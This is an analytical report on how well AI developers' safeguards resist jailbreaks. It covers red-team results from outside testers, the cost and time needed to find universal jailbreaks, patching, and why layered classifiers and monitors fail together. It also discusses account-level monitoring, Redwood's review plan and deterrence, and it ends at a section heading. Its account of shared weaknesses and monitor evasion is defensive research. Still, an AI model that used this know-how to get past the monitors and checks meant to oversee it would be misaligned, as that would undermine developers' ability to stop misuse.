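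The two companies' red-team results can't be compared directly. Anthropic tested the whole guarded system and reported breaks per thousand attempts. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's card cover the model without the production classifiers. In one of these tests, an automated attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every one of a fixed number of attempts. This result is closer than a per-attempt rate to the chance of stopping a persistent adversary, but it covers only one layer of the defence.

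Google (2026) likewise describes safety filters outside its models as additional layers of protection. Google DeepMind publishes its safety information in short model cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon that it updated in October 2026, and in separate reports on severe risks, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The framework behind that report covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation.

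SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the OpenAI model, with its biology classifiers off, rarely refused the requests in one test of dangerous biology. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all even without the classifiers.

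## How much do AI safeguards stop when outside testers adapt?

Skilled outside testers can still get past the safeguards on most leading AI models, but some models take far more effort to break than others. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Its experts found some within minutes, while others took hours. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, published the results of an automated search for jailbreaks in four leading models. It broke two of them for under $300 each. It found no universal jailbreak in the other two, so they are harder to break, but they may still have one.

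### Attempts, hours and dollars

Independent testers measure safeguards in three ways. Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The AI Security Institute reports how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI reports how much money an attacker would have to spend to find one.

The success rate per attempt is easy to compare across dozens of models, but it depends on which attacks the testers include. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 2%. If the testers then add 1,000 crude attempts that all fail, the rate falls to 1%, even though the safeguards haven't changed. The rate also leaves out how many attempts an adversary can make and whether those attempts improve over time.

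The hours an expert needs to break safeguards account for adaptation, because the expert learns from each failure. This measure is also close to what Clymer and colleagues need to estimate risk, since their estimate depends on how long safeguards delay an adversary. But the result depends on the expert's skill and luck, and usually comes from one team. It covers only the time to the first success, so it doesn't show how many other ways there are to break the safeguards.

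Measuring the cost of automated attacks in money makes it possible to compare them with each other and with an adversary's budget. This measure leaves out the skill needed to build the attacking tool. The price will also tend to fall as computing gets cheaper, even if the safeguards stay the same.

### A few breaks in every hundred attempts

In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scored 54 models on how well they resisted attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, in both single messages and longer conversations. The table gives the scores for three models from November 2026. The last column shows what the biological scores would mean for someone who made 20 independent attempts.

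| Model | Chance of a break per attempt, chemical | Chance of a break per attempt, biological | Chance that at least one of 20 biological attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 72% |

The public contests that supply Gray Swan's attacks show that real attempts are far from independent. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who made 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, did, and they averaged 133 successes each.

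Most participants never got anything through, and many of them probably gave up early. The successes came from a minority, who presumably found something that worked and kept using it. The 2.8% average is therefore too high for most participants and probably much too low for the best of them.

In a contest that Gray Swan ran in late November, the success rate of attempts also varied by model, from 0.3% on the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% on the least resistant.

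None of these rates is directly comparable with Anthropic's own result of one serious break in 198,000 attempts. That is about five per million, while a rate of 1.4% is 14,000 per million. Most of the difference probably comes from what the testers counted. Anthropic counted only attacks that got detailed answers to most of its target questions, while a single harmful answer may be enough to count as a break in Gray Swan's tests.

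Averages also mix attacks that never change with attacks that adapt. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) separated them. The researchers made hundreds of thousands of attempts on the two Claude models, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three AI judges checked every apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most of the attacks, including nearly all of the fixed ones. Most of the successes came from attacks that used the model's earlier responses to improve the next attempt.

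The Claude models did much better than the published defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, but their remaining weakness was also to adaptive attacks. They would have scored nearly full marks on a test with only fixed attacks.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises two years of tests in which the Institute's staff posed as attackers and tried to get answers that break a developer's rules. The universal jailbreaks they found reliably produced such answers, which were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This result is worse for defenders than Anthropic's measurements, in which two attacks on an older version of its classifiers made the model considerably less accurate on science questions.

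The Institute's best-known result compares two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to find one in the later model.

The comparison is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but the exact ratio is less reliable, partly because it comes from only one pair of models. The experts also broke the earlier model using a weakness that was already public, so they spent the 10 minutes finding and applying somebody else's work. They had to develop a new attack for the later model. Much of the 40-fold difference may therefore be because the earlier model's developer hadn't fixed a known weakness.

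The later model's safeguards made a jailbreak much harder to find but only slightly less effective. The experts' jailbreak for the earlier model succeeded on 98% of requests, and the one for the later model succeeded on 89%. If the person who finds a jailbreak shares it, others can use it without spending seven hours looking for one.

Specialists did the seven hours of work, and the AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. The institute also cautions that how readily a model answers may be a poor guide to risk, because the answer could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

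The Institute found large differences in other comparisons as well:

| What the experts compared | Time to break the weaker case | Time to break the stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| Other misuse and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
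| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In 2026 the Institute reported that its researchers had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had given them, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps.

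The Institute next tested GPT-5.6, with similar results. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release, according to OpenAI's system card, as cited by the security company Penligent. The experts developed some of the jailbreaks within hours, and using them seemed not to reduce the model's hacking ability.

The six hours needed for GPT-5.5 is much longer than the 10 minutes the Institute's experts needed for non-biological misuse in its 2025 comparison. Developers may have extended strong protection beyond biology since then, but the models and requests were different, so the longer time is only weak evidence of that.

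### Why protection is uneven

Breaking the same model's safeguards can take 30 times as long for biological misuse as for another kind of harm. One reason is that developers often train a monitoring model to recognise one category of misuse, which leaves the others with weaker protection. The AI Security Institute suggests another reason, which is that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend because the developer can block requests without annoying many honest customers. Cybersecurity is harder to defend because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

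Protection can be uneven even within a single category. The Institute found that models answered some malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak. A reported detection rate of 95% for "biological misuse" may therefore combine a rate close to 100% on the topics the developer thought about with a much lower rate on those it missed.

In July 2025 CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, found the same unevenness in misuse detectors that companies sell for use alongside AI models. Some recognised familiar jailbreaks but caught hardly any harmful questions asked directly. A general-purpose language model did much better when asked whether each question was harmful. Testing those detectors only on well-known jailbreaks would have greatly overstated how much misuse they catch.

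The AI Security Institute found almost no sign that models become harder to misuse as they become more capable. It compared the scores of models from six developers on a benchmark of difficult science questions with how well the models resisted attacks from a public contest. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

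The statistic doesn't fully support that conclusion. A low R² shows that capability predicts resistance poorly, but not what predicts it well. The evidence that effort matters comes mainly from what the Institute has seen while working with developers, some of whom added new layers of protection before their models became harder to break.

SecureBio found weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, when its classifiers were off. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused more at the same stage. The newer model's capability did not prevent this decline in refusals.

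### Four models and a hundredfold difference in price

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models under the same automated attacks and conditions. The researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts covering several kinds of severe harm, including chemical, biological and cyber misuse. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker with their toolkit would have to spend to find one.

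| Model | Outcome | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Broken | $24 for cyber misuse, $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Broken | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The researchers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models. A person could find some of the ingredients on public forums and in code repositories in about 15 minutes.

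Testing every developer's safeguards the same way is fairer than comparing developers' own claims, since each developer picks its own questions and its own definition of success. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, an attack that answered six of eight target questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The same attack would fall just short of FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak, which requires answers to more than three quarters of the questions.

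The prices measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with one existing toolkit, and aren't market prices. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to build something like that toolkit. But FAR.AI based its main figures on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from what worked could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

Even $14,000 is not much for some adversaries. It is less than half the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues used to define a novice, and a state could easily afford it. A price of $58 would stop hardly anyone with access to the tool. The higher price should matter most to adversaries with little money or patience, especially if the developer closes their accounts while they are still searching.

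### What "not broken" can and can't mean

A result such as "no universal jailbreak below $14,000" means that finding one by the method tested would probably cost more than $14,000. The cost might be $15,000 or $15 million, and another method might cost much less.

Some arithmetic shows how little an unsuccessful search can rule out. If a tool tests one candidate attack after another, then

average cost of finding a universal jailbreak = cost of testing one candidate ÷ share of candidates that are universal jailbreaks

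Suppose a tester tries 10,000 candidates at $1 each, and none is a universal jailbreak. If 3 in 10,000 candidates were universal jailbreaks, the tester would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none. The result therefore only just rules out a share that high at the usual 95% level, and lower shares, including zero, remain possible. At 3 in 10,000, finding a universal jailbreak would cost about $3,300 on average. So the failed $10,000 search is good evidence only that the average cost is above about $3,300, and only for the kind of candidates the tool produces.

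This bound can't be converted into a detection rate, because the price depends on whether any single attack works reliably enough to count, not on how many requests the safeguards block overall. In a hypothetical example, a tester tries 10,000 attacks on each of two models, using 20 harmful requests per attack, for a total of 200,000 requests per model.

- On Model A, one attack gets answers to 16 of the 20 requests and all the others fail completely. The model has blocked 99.99% of attempts, but the tester has found a universal jailbreak.
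- On Model B, every attack gets an answer to exactly one of the 20 requests. The model has blocked only 95% of attempts, but the tester has found no universal jailbreak.

Model A would be safer if people picked attacks at random and gave up after a few tries. But once the successful attack became known, anyone could use it on Model A and succeed 80% of the time. A leaderboard would rank Model A first by breaks per attempt but Model B first by the cost of a universal jailbreak. Model B would be the better choice against organised groups, who can search for the one attack that works and share it.

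The results for GPT-5.6 show that the testing method matters. The AI Security Institute's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release, while FAR.AI found none in GPT-5.6 Sol afterwards. OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. But the Institute's experts could also invent new attacks, while FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known ones. FAR.AI tested a representative set of attacks, deliberately held some back, and describes its leaderboard as a floor that doesn't certify any model as secure.

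### Does quick patching make old breaks irrelevant?

Developers can fairly reply that most of these results describe weaknesses they have already fixed. Testers report jailbreaks to the developer, who closes them before the public reads about them.

There is good evidence that developers can quickly fix weaknesses that outside testers report. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on October 30, 2026, and received the corrected version a week later, before the model's release on November 17. OpenAI also reproduced and blocked the specific attacks that the AI Security Institute had reported before it released GPT-5.6.

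A fixed attack doesn't mean that the next one will be hard to find, however. According to Penligent, the Institute expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to turn up similar jailbreaks, and its record of finding one in each round suggests that it was right to. What matters to an adversary is whether any jailbreak works today. A rough model of this is

share of time with a working jailbreak = P ÷ (F + P)

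where F is the average time adversaries take to find a new jailbreak after a fix, and P is the average time the developer takes to notice and close it. If both the search and the fix take a day, a jailbreak works half the time. If the search takes a day and the fix takes a week, one works 88% of the time. If the search takes 30 days and the fix takes one day, the figure drops to 3%.

Quick patching therefore helps most on models that are already hard to break, and much less on a model that an expert can break again within hours. The formula also treats adversaries as a single team. Thousands of people searching at once would shorten F, and a group that kept its jailbreak secret would lengthen P. Outside testers report what they find, so the speed of the resulting fixes is close to a best case.

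Outside testers also can't always check the fixes. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the Institute broke them, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying how well the final version worked. OpenAI may well have fixed the weaknesses, but without a retest, outsiders had only the company's word for it.

Fixes also don't always reach the next model. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its *Security Stress Test*, an old, publicly known attack still worked unchanged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so its developer can't patch copies already downloaded. The cheapest breaks in the comparison of four models also relied partly on public material. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against each class. If so, patching could stop these particular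 breaks, but the developers of the weaker models hadn't yet done it.

Updates after release can change test results in either direction, so every score should have a date. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), researchers regularly rerun a fixed set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on models from ten developers. Most scores barely changed between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57% within days. A month-old test of that model would have given the wrong picture of how strict its safeguards were. A fixed set of prompts can't show whether the change also made the model easier for an adaptive adversary to break.

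## Do several layers of defence add up?

Several layers of defence stop more misuse than one, but usually much less than they would if they failed independently. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts would let 0.1% through. But if one attempt in twenty exploits a weakness all three share, about 5% get through, and more layers of the same kind barely help. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons and when being blocked leaves the adversary worse off.

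### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can put safeguards before, inside and after it.

| Layer | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Keeps dangerous material out of what the model learns | Removes knowledge that honest users need too |
| Identity checks and verified access | Restrict risky abilities to people the developer has checked | A malicious person may have genuine credentials |
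| Trained refusals | Get the model to turn down harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
| Classifiers | Score requests and answers, and block the suspicious ones | Unfamiliar attacks |
| Account-level monitoring | Looks for patterns across one user's requests | Works only while the user keeps the same account |
| Human review | Lets experts judge what the software flags | Slow and expensive |
| Bans and reports to authorities | Cut the user off and may start an investigation | May come after the user has already had some help |
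| Physical controls, such as DNA screening | Make dangerous materials harder to get | No use against cyberattacks |

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey that the research organisations GovAI and SAIF published in August 2026, sorts what leading developers do into five practices. Developers shape the model itself by filtering its training data and by training it further afterwards, for example to refuse harmful requests. They control how people use it through monitoring and access control. The fifth practice, testing before release, helps developers decide how strong the other safeguards need to be but doesn't directly stop anyone.

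It is hard to tell from public documents how well these practices work. The International AI Safety Report finds limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across real-world uses, and large differences in how much developers disclose. *Beyond Training* (2026) catalogues the controls that providers describe publicly, but such descriptions can be incomplete. Anthropic, for example, has not published a full list of reasons for refusal or documented a way to appeal against a refusal.

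Some of the catalogued controls are also optional. OpenAI offers a free tool that checks text and images for harmful content, and Google suggests that its cloud customers use Gemini as a moderator. Both help an honest business screen its own users, but neither does anything about a customer who is the adversary. (Both companies run safeguards of their own as well.)

Other developers make looser commitments. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) notes that Meta's safety framework gave examples of safeguards, such as misuse filtering and staged release, without committing to a fixed set. xAI's framework mentioned safety training and filters on both requests and answers, which sounds like a layered defence, but FAR.AI could break xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58.

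*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of those tests and shows that the protection was uneven. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas tested, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. A list of a company's defensive layers is therefore a poor guide to how much misuse they stop.

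### How a shared weakness changes the arithmetic

If layers fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through all of them is the product of their failure rates. With a shared weakness, it is

share getting through = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

where s is the share of attempts that exploit the weakness, q is the chance that a single layer misses any other attempt, and n is the number of layers. In every row below, each layer stops 90% of attempts when tested alone. (For the layers with a shared weakness, that means q is about 5.3%.)

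| Defence | Share of attempts that gets through |
|---|---|
| One layer | 10% |
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a weakness that 5% of attempts exploit | 5.0% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | 5.0% |
| The same three, plus an independent fourth | 0.5% |

Fifty times as much misuse gets through in the third row as in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to test the whole system, because testing each layer separately gives the same results for both.

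The 5% can also rise, because adversaries who learn of a shared weakness will use it more. If half of all attempts exploit it, that half gets through. Testers have found that a layered pipeline can do far worse under targeted testing than on a fixed test set.

Layers are still worth having. OpenAI's classifiers, for example, made up for the weak refusals that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Timm and colleagues recommend several failsafes for this reason and compare them to an aeroplane that can land safely after one engine fails. The comparison fits accidental gaps like the weak refusals, but an adversary can search for a weakness that the layers share and use it to defeat them all at once.

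A layer can also be independent but too weak to matter. A DNA company never sees the customer's conversations with an AI model, so its screening should share few weaknesses with a classifier. But if the screening stops only 5% of dangerous orders, as in the covert test of 38 providers, it would reduce the 5.0% in the table to about 4.8%.

### What makes AI layers fail together

The layers around an AI model are often trained on the same examples, as Anthropic's first request and answer classifiers were. If the people preparing those examples didn't think of a kind of attack, neither classifier would be trained to recognise it.

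Developers may also build several layers from similar models. A monitor that shares most of its training with the model it watches is likely to fail on some of the same requests. But developers can't tell from the design of two layers how much their failures overlap, so they have to measure it. Anthropic's probe, for example, depends on the guarded model's own activations but still complemented a separate classifier well.

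A third cause is that most layers rely solely on the same conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that a model has to infer who is asking, and why, from text that the user supplies. A convincing false account of the user's purpose may mislead the model, the classifier and a human reviewer, and only information from outside the conversation can correct the error.

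Some layers act only on what an earlier layer has flagged. Reviewers usually see only what the classifiers flag, and most bans follow a review. A request that the classifiers miss therefore usually avoids both review and a ban, so the three layers amount to one. Customer checks at DNA companies depend on the screening software in the same way.

Developers can reduce the overlap. OpenAI trains its models and monitors separately. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, suggests using monitors built on different base models, trained on different examples and shown different parts of the exchange. According to the paper, a monitor that sees less of an exchange is harder to attack but also worse at its normal task of detecting misuse. The paper also suggests sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged conversations, which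 would make the reviewers less dependent on the classifiers.

Filtering training data differs from these layers because a jailbreak has much less to draw out if the model never learned how to do something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes interventions at this stage as potentially powerful but expensive, prone to error and slow to test. Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity, since a developer can leave out virology and still have a useful general model, but much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming.

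Measuring how well combined layers work is still at an early stage. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls the field of safeguards for advanced models nascent. The Forum says some developers and outside researchers have begun trying to use tests of individual safeguards to estimate the risk that remains when they are combined. Any figure quoted today for a whole stack of AI safeguards probably relies on an assumption about how independent the layers are.

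### What happens after a block

A screen that only refuses lets an adversary keep trying. Suppose each try gets through 5% of the time, and each block leads to a ban with probability b. The adversary either succeeds at once, or is blocked, escapes a ban and starts again, so the chance P of eventual success satisfies

P = 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − b) × P

which gives

P = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95b)

This assumes that the tries are independent, that the adversary never gives up, and that a banned user cannot return. The last column of the table relaxes the third assumption by allowing the adversary up to five accounts.

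| Chance that a block leads to a ban | Eventual success with one account | Eventual success with up to five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 | 5% | 23% |

Every row uses the same classifier. In the one-account case, raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 helps about as much as cutting the classifier's misses from one try in 20 to one in 100, which would give 9%. A developer that has spent years on its classifier may therefore gain more from a team that follows up the flags than from improving the classifier further.

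It can't ban everyone it blocks, though. The scientist in the earlier example got about one mistaken refusal a week. If one block in ten led to a ban, that scientist would keep an account for about ten weeks on average. If one in two did, the average would be about two weeks. People therefore have to review blocks before they lead to bans, and the reviewers have to be good at distinguishing a legitimate but frustrated virologist from a dangerous one.

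Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned, how many appeals it has handled and how many law enforcement requests it has received, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that it disrupted every operation it describes, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The only misuse it detected that involved its Fable or Mythos models was one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model).

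A ban can also come too late, as it did with the rocket builders in Yemen. The formula for P counts a ban as a complete success for the defender. That is right if the adversary needed one decisive answer and never got it, but it overstates the defender's success if the adversary had been collecting useful answers for months.

### Knowing who is asking

Bans last longer if the developer knows who its users are. An adversary who needs a new passport for each account will have fewer accounts than one who needs a new email address, so the odds move back towards those in the one-account column. Identity checks also make prosecution a more serious threat.

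Verified access uses the same information to decide what a person may ask for. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can send identical questions, so a classifier that sees only the text must refuse both or answer both. If the developer has confirmed that one of them works in a suitable laboratory, it can answer that person and refuse the other. In the hypothetical service with 5,000 refusals, half went to working biologists and chemists. If verification let them avoid those refusals, the total would drop to about 2,500 with the threshold unchanged for everyone else.

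Verified users face weaker screening, so a malicious insider gains the most from verification. A developer can limit the damage by still monitoring verified users and by approving them for one subject at a time.

Access control matters even more for AI models that specialise in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that these models cannot refuse a request because they work on sequences and structures and cannot assess a user's intent. It calls access control the most consequential layer for them because access determines whether a developer can enforce the later layers. A developer can monitor a model that it hosts, but not a copy that somebody has downloaded.

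### Harm spread over many requests

Most screens judge one conversation at a time, so they can miss harm that is visible only across several. Before a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A service that flagged everyone who asked such questions would flag many people with ordinary reasons for asking, such as hunters and holidaymakers.

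*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) measured how much it helps to track a user over time. The researchers first needed questions that weak models could not answer and well-guarded ones would refuse, since a question that any free model answers can't show whether a safeguard matters. They kept 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates and added others on cybersecurity.

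They then tested whether detectors could recognise requests that each contained only a small part of a harmful task. The scores below are the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, as released | One request | 60% |
| Small classifier, after training on similar examples | One request | 76% |
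| Small classifier, after the same training | A user's history | 79% |
| Larger model | One request | 71% |
| Larger model | A user's history | 86% |

The small classifier did much better on ordinary jailbreaks, scoring 71% as released and 89% after training. Requests that contain only part of a task are harder to recognise because many of them are harmless on their own.

The system keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's whole history and has a model read them together to judge that user. This requires little storage and adds only one check. The history helped the larger model far more than the smaller one, probably because connecting weak clues takes some reasoning. The method should therefore work better as developers' monitoring models improve.

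An 86% score is good enough for deciding whom a human should look at first, but much too low for automatic bans when misuse is very rare. Brown and colleagues also found that users who adapted to the defence could still substantially increase false alarms for every classifier tested.

Their test assumed that each person keeps one account. A determined adversary might open several, but the researchers point out that this takes money and effort and can leave a pattern for the developer to notice. They cite an espionage campaign whose requests looked plausible in isolation. Anthropic disrupted it in 2025, partly by identifying and banning the accounts behind it.

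### Redwood's case for monitoring and review

Redwood Research argues that a developer could prevent catastrophic misuse even if people could jailbreak all of its models. The argument depends on the assumption that a small group without top expertise would need answers to hundreds or thousands of requests to make a biological weapon, and the developer has to catch only one of those requests.

Its plan for biology starts by removing virology and related material from the main model's training data. Scientists who need that knowledge would use a separate model, at perhaps five times the price, after showing a passport or similar proof of identity. Several different monitors would watch the traffic, and experts would read the most suspicious requests. Anyone they found seeking a weapon or trying to jailbreak the system would permanently lose access, and suspected bioterrorists would also be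 reported to the FBI.

The monitors can then be surprisingly poor. Suppose they send 0.1% of harmless requests to the experts and catch a competent adversary's harmful request only 5% of the time. If the project takes 100 such requests, the chance of catching the adversary before the end is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Redwood would check this with red teams that know the general design and may prepare on other models. The system would pass if no team could make about 50 varied requests without a very high chance of getting caught. Unlike in a static test, the testers would adapt, and the test would cover the whole system, including the human reviewers.

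The 99.4% figure holds only if each request has an independent chance of detection. If one adversary in ten had found an approach that the monitors never flag, the chance of catching a random adversary would drop to about 89%. A project of 1,000 requests would then be barely easier to catch than one of 100, because repeated checks, like extra layers, don't help against a weakness they all share. Redwood's answer is that an adversary can't search for such an approach on the live system without risking a ban each time it fails. This is a good answer if identity checks work, but a weaker one if the adversary can prepare somewhere else, as its own red teams would.

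The number of requests matters just as much. With the same monitors, the chance of catching someone falls to 79% for a project of 30 requests and 40% for one of 10. Redwood acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough for some projects. It doubts that they would help much with bioterrorism, but calls this a possible crux. That doubt was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, because a model that surpasses human experts could do more of the difficult work in a single answer.

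The more adversaries try, the more likely it is that one succeeds. If 200 groups tried, each with a 0.6% chance of finishing undetected, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one did. Redwood proposes monitoring the number of attempts. If more than three FBI investigations into attempted weapons were open at once, the developer would either shut down the biology service or spend much more on reviewing it. This rule would probably work against a steady stream of attempts, but it gives no protection if the first group finishes undetected.

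Thousands of people already make a living from cybercrime, so the main danger is that AI makes their work cheaper. Redwood estimates that a developer might keep the damage below $100 million by letting no more than 100,000 harmful requests through, a much looser target than for biology. But the monitoring would have to cover the developer's main service, where passport checks may be impractical and users expect privacy.

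Human review on that scale is expensive. Redwood suggests that humans might read the most suspicious 0.01% of requests. If a service receives 2 billion requests a day, that is 200,000. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts, every day of the year. A large AI company could afford this, but it would have to find enough people who can tell a criminal's request from a security engineer's.

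As Redwood says, the plan covers only models that a developer hosts, and it is harder to apply if customers can train the model further on material the monitors have never seen. Under the plan, a company would also charge biologists more, check their passports, read some of their questions and occasionally ban one by mistake. A competitor that did none of this would be cheaper and more convenient, a problem careful DNA companies also face.

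## Does partial screening deter misuse or move it elsewhere?

Partial screening both deters misuse and moves it elsewhere. It deters people when the penalty is severe and getting caught seems likely enough to worry about, and it moves them elsewhere when another route is nearly as good. In 1995 Peru's air force intercepted about 13% of drug flights to Colombia and deterred most of the rest, but within four years new coca fields in Colombia had roughly made up for the crop lost in Peru. AI developers can rarely threaten anyone with prison, and a person they refuse can switch to another model in minutes. Screening by AI developers therefore probably displaces more misuse than it deters, at least for harms that open-weight models can already help with.

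### How a small risk can put off most smugglers

The best-known case for deterrence comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government. Anthony, Crane and Hanson (2000), in *Deterrence Effects and Peru's Force-Down/Shoot-Down Policy*, built a model from interviews with 112 drug smugglers in federal prisons. Interviewers had asked the smugglers what risk of capture they would accept. Their answers suggested that everyone ignores the risk up to some threshold, and that above it the share of people still willing to smuggle falls roughly in proportion as the risk grows:

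share still willing = t ÷ p

share of smuggling stopped = 1 − (1 − p) × (t ÷ p)

In both formulas, p is the chance of interception and t is the threshold. They apply only when p is above t, and the fitted curve is very slightly steeper. If t is 5% and p is 10%, half the smugglers give up and patrols catch a tenth of the others. Smuggling falls by 55%, although patrols intercept only 10% of the loads that set out.

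The threshold depends on what happens to people who get caught. The last column below applies the formula to a 10% chance of interception.

| Worst likely outcome for the smuggler | Risk at which deterrence starts | Share of smuggling stopped at 10% interception |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Up to 2% | 82% or more |
| Prison, for someone who knows what it is like | 2% to 5% | 55% to 82% |
| Prison, for someone who doesn't | 5% to 13% | 10% to 55% |
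| Loss of the boat or plane | 13% to 30% | 10% |
| Loss of the drugs only | 30% or more | 10% |

In the last two rows, the screen stops only the attempts it catches. AI screening usually belongs in those rows or below them, since a refused user loses a few minutes and perhaps an account. A high detection rate doesn't change this, because deterrence depends on the chance of the penalty rather than the chance of a refusal. If a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests but only one block in a thousand leads to a prosecution, each harmful request carries about a 0.1% risk of prosecution, far below any threshold for prison in the table.

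### What happened over Peru

Anthony and colleagues tested the model on flights that carried coca base, the raw material for cocaine, from Peru to laboratories in Colombia. Three campaigns between 1989 and 1995 seldom intercepted more than 2.5% of the known flights, and most pilots kept flying. In March 1995 Peru, with American radar and intelligence support, began to shoot down planes that ignored orders to land. Over the next nine months it intercepted an average of 13% of flights, and the researchers estimate it deterred another 64%. The fee for flying a 500 kg load rose from under $20,000, when nobody opposed the flights, to $200,000 or more. In later years, interception rates of 7% to 12% kept air traffic below a tenth of its old level.

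Peru also made about the same number of interceptions each month, so the risk to the remaining pilots rose as others quit. AI developers shouldn't expect much of this effect. Most of the flags their reviewers read are false alarms, which keep coming at the same rate when misuse falls, so reviewers gain little time to spend on the misuse that remains.

The evidence is weaker than the curve suggests. Anthony and colleagues made more than 20 adjustments to the raw data, and one of their ten periods contains only two interceptions. They estimated the threshold for lethal force at 1.2%, plus or minus half a percentage point, but told planners to allow for up to 3%. The interviews are also an odd basis for a theory of deterrence, because everyone interviewed had smuggled anyway. Still, the drop in flights was large and sudden, and the researchers found no other event that could plausibly have been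 the main cause.

A frightening penalty also makes false positives more harmful. In 1992, during one of the earlier campaigns, Peruvian pilots fired on an American military plane and killed an airman. An AI developer could deter more people by reporting every flagged user to the police, but nearly all of those users would be innocent.

### Smugglers who would carry on anyway

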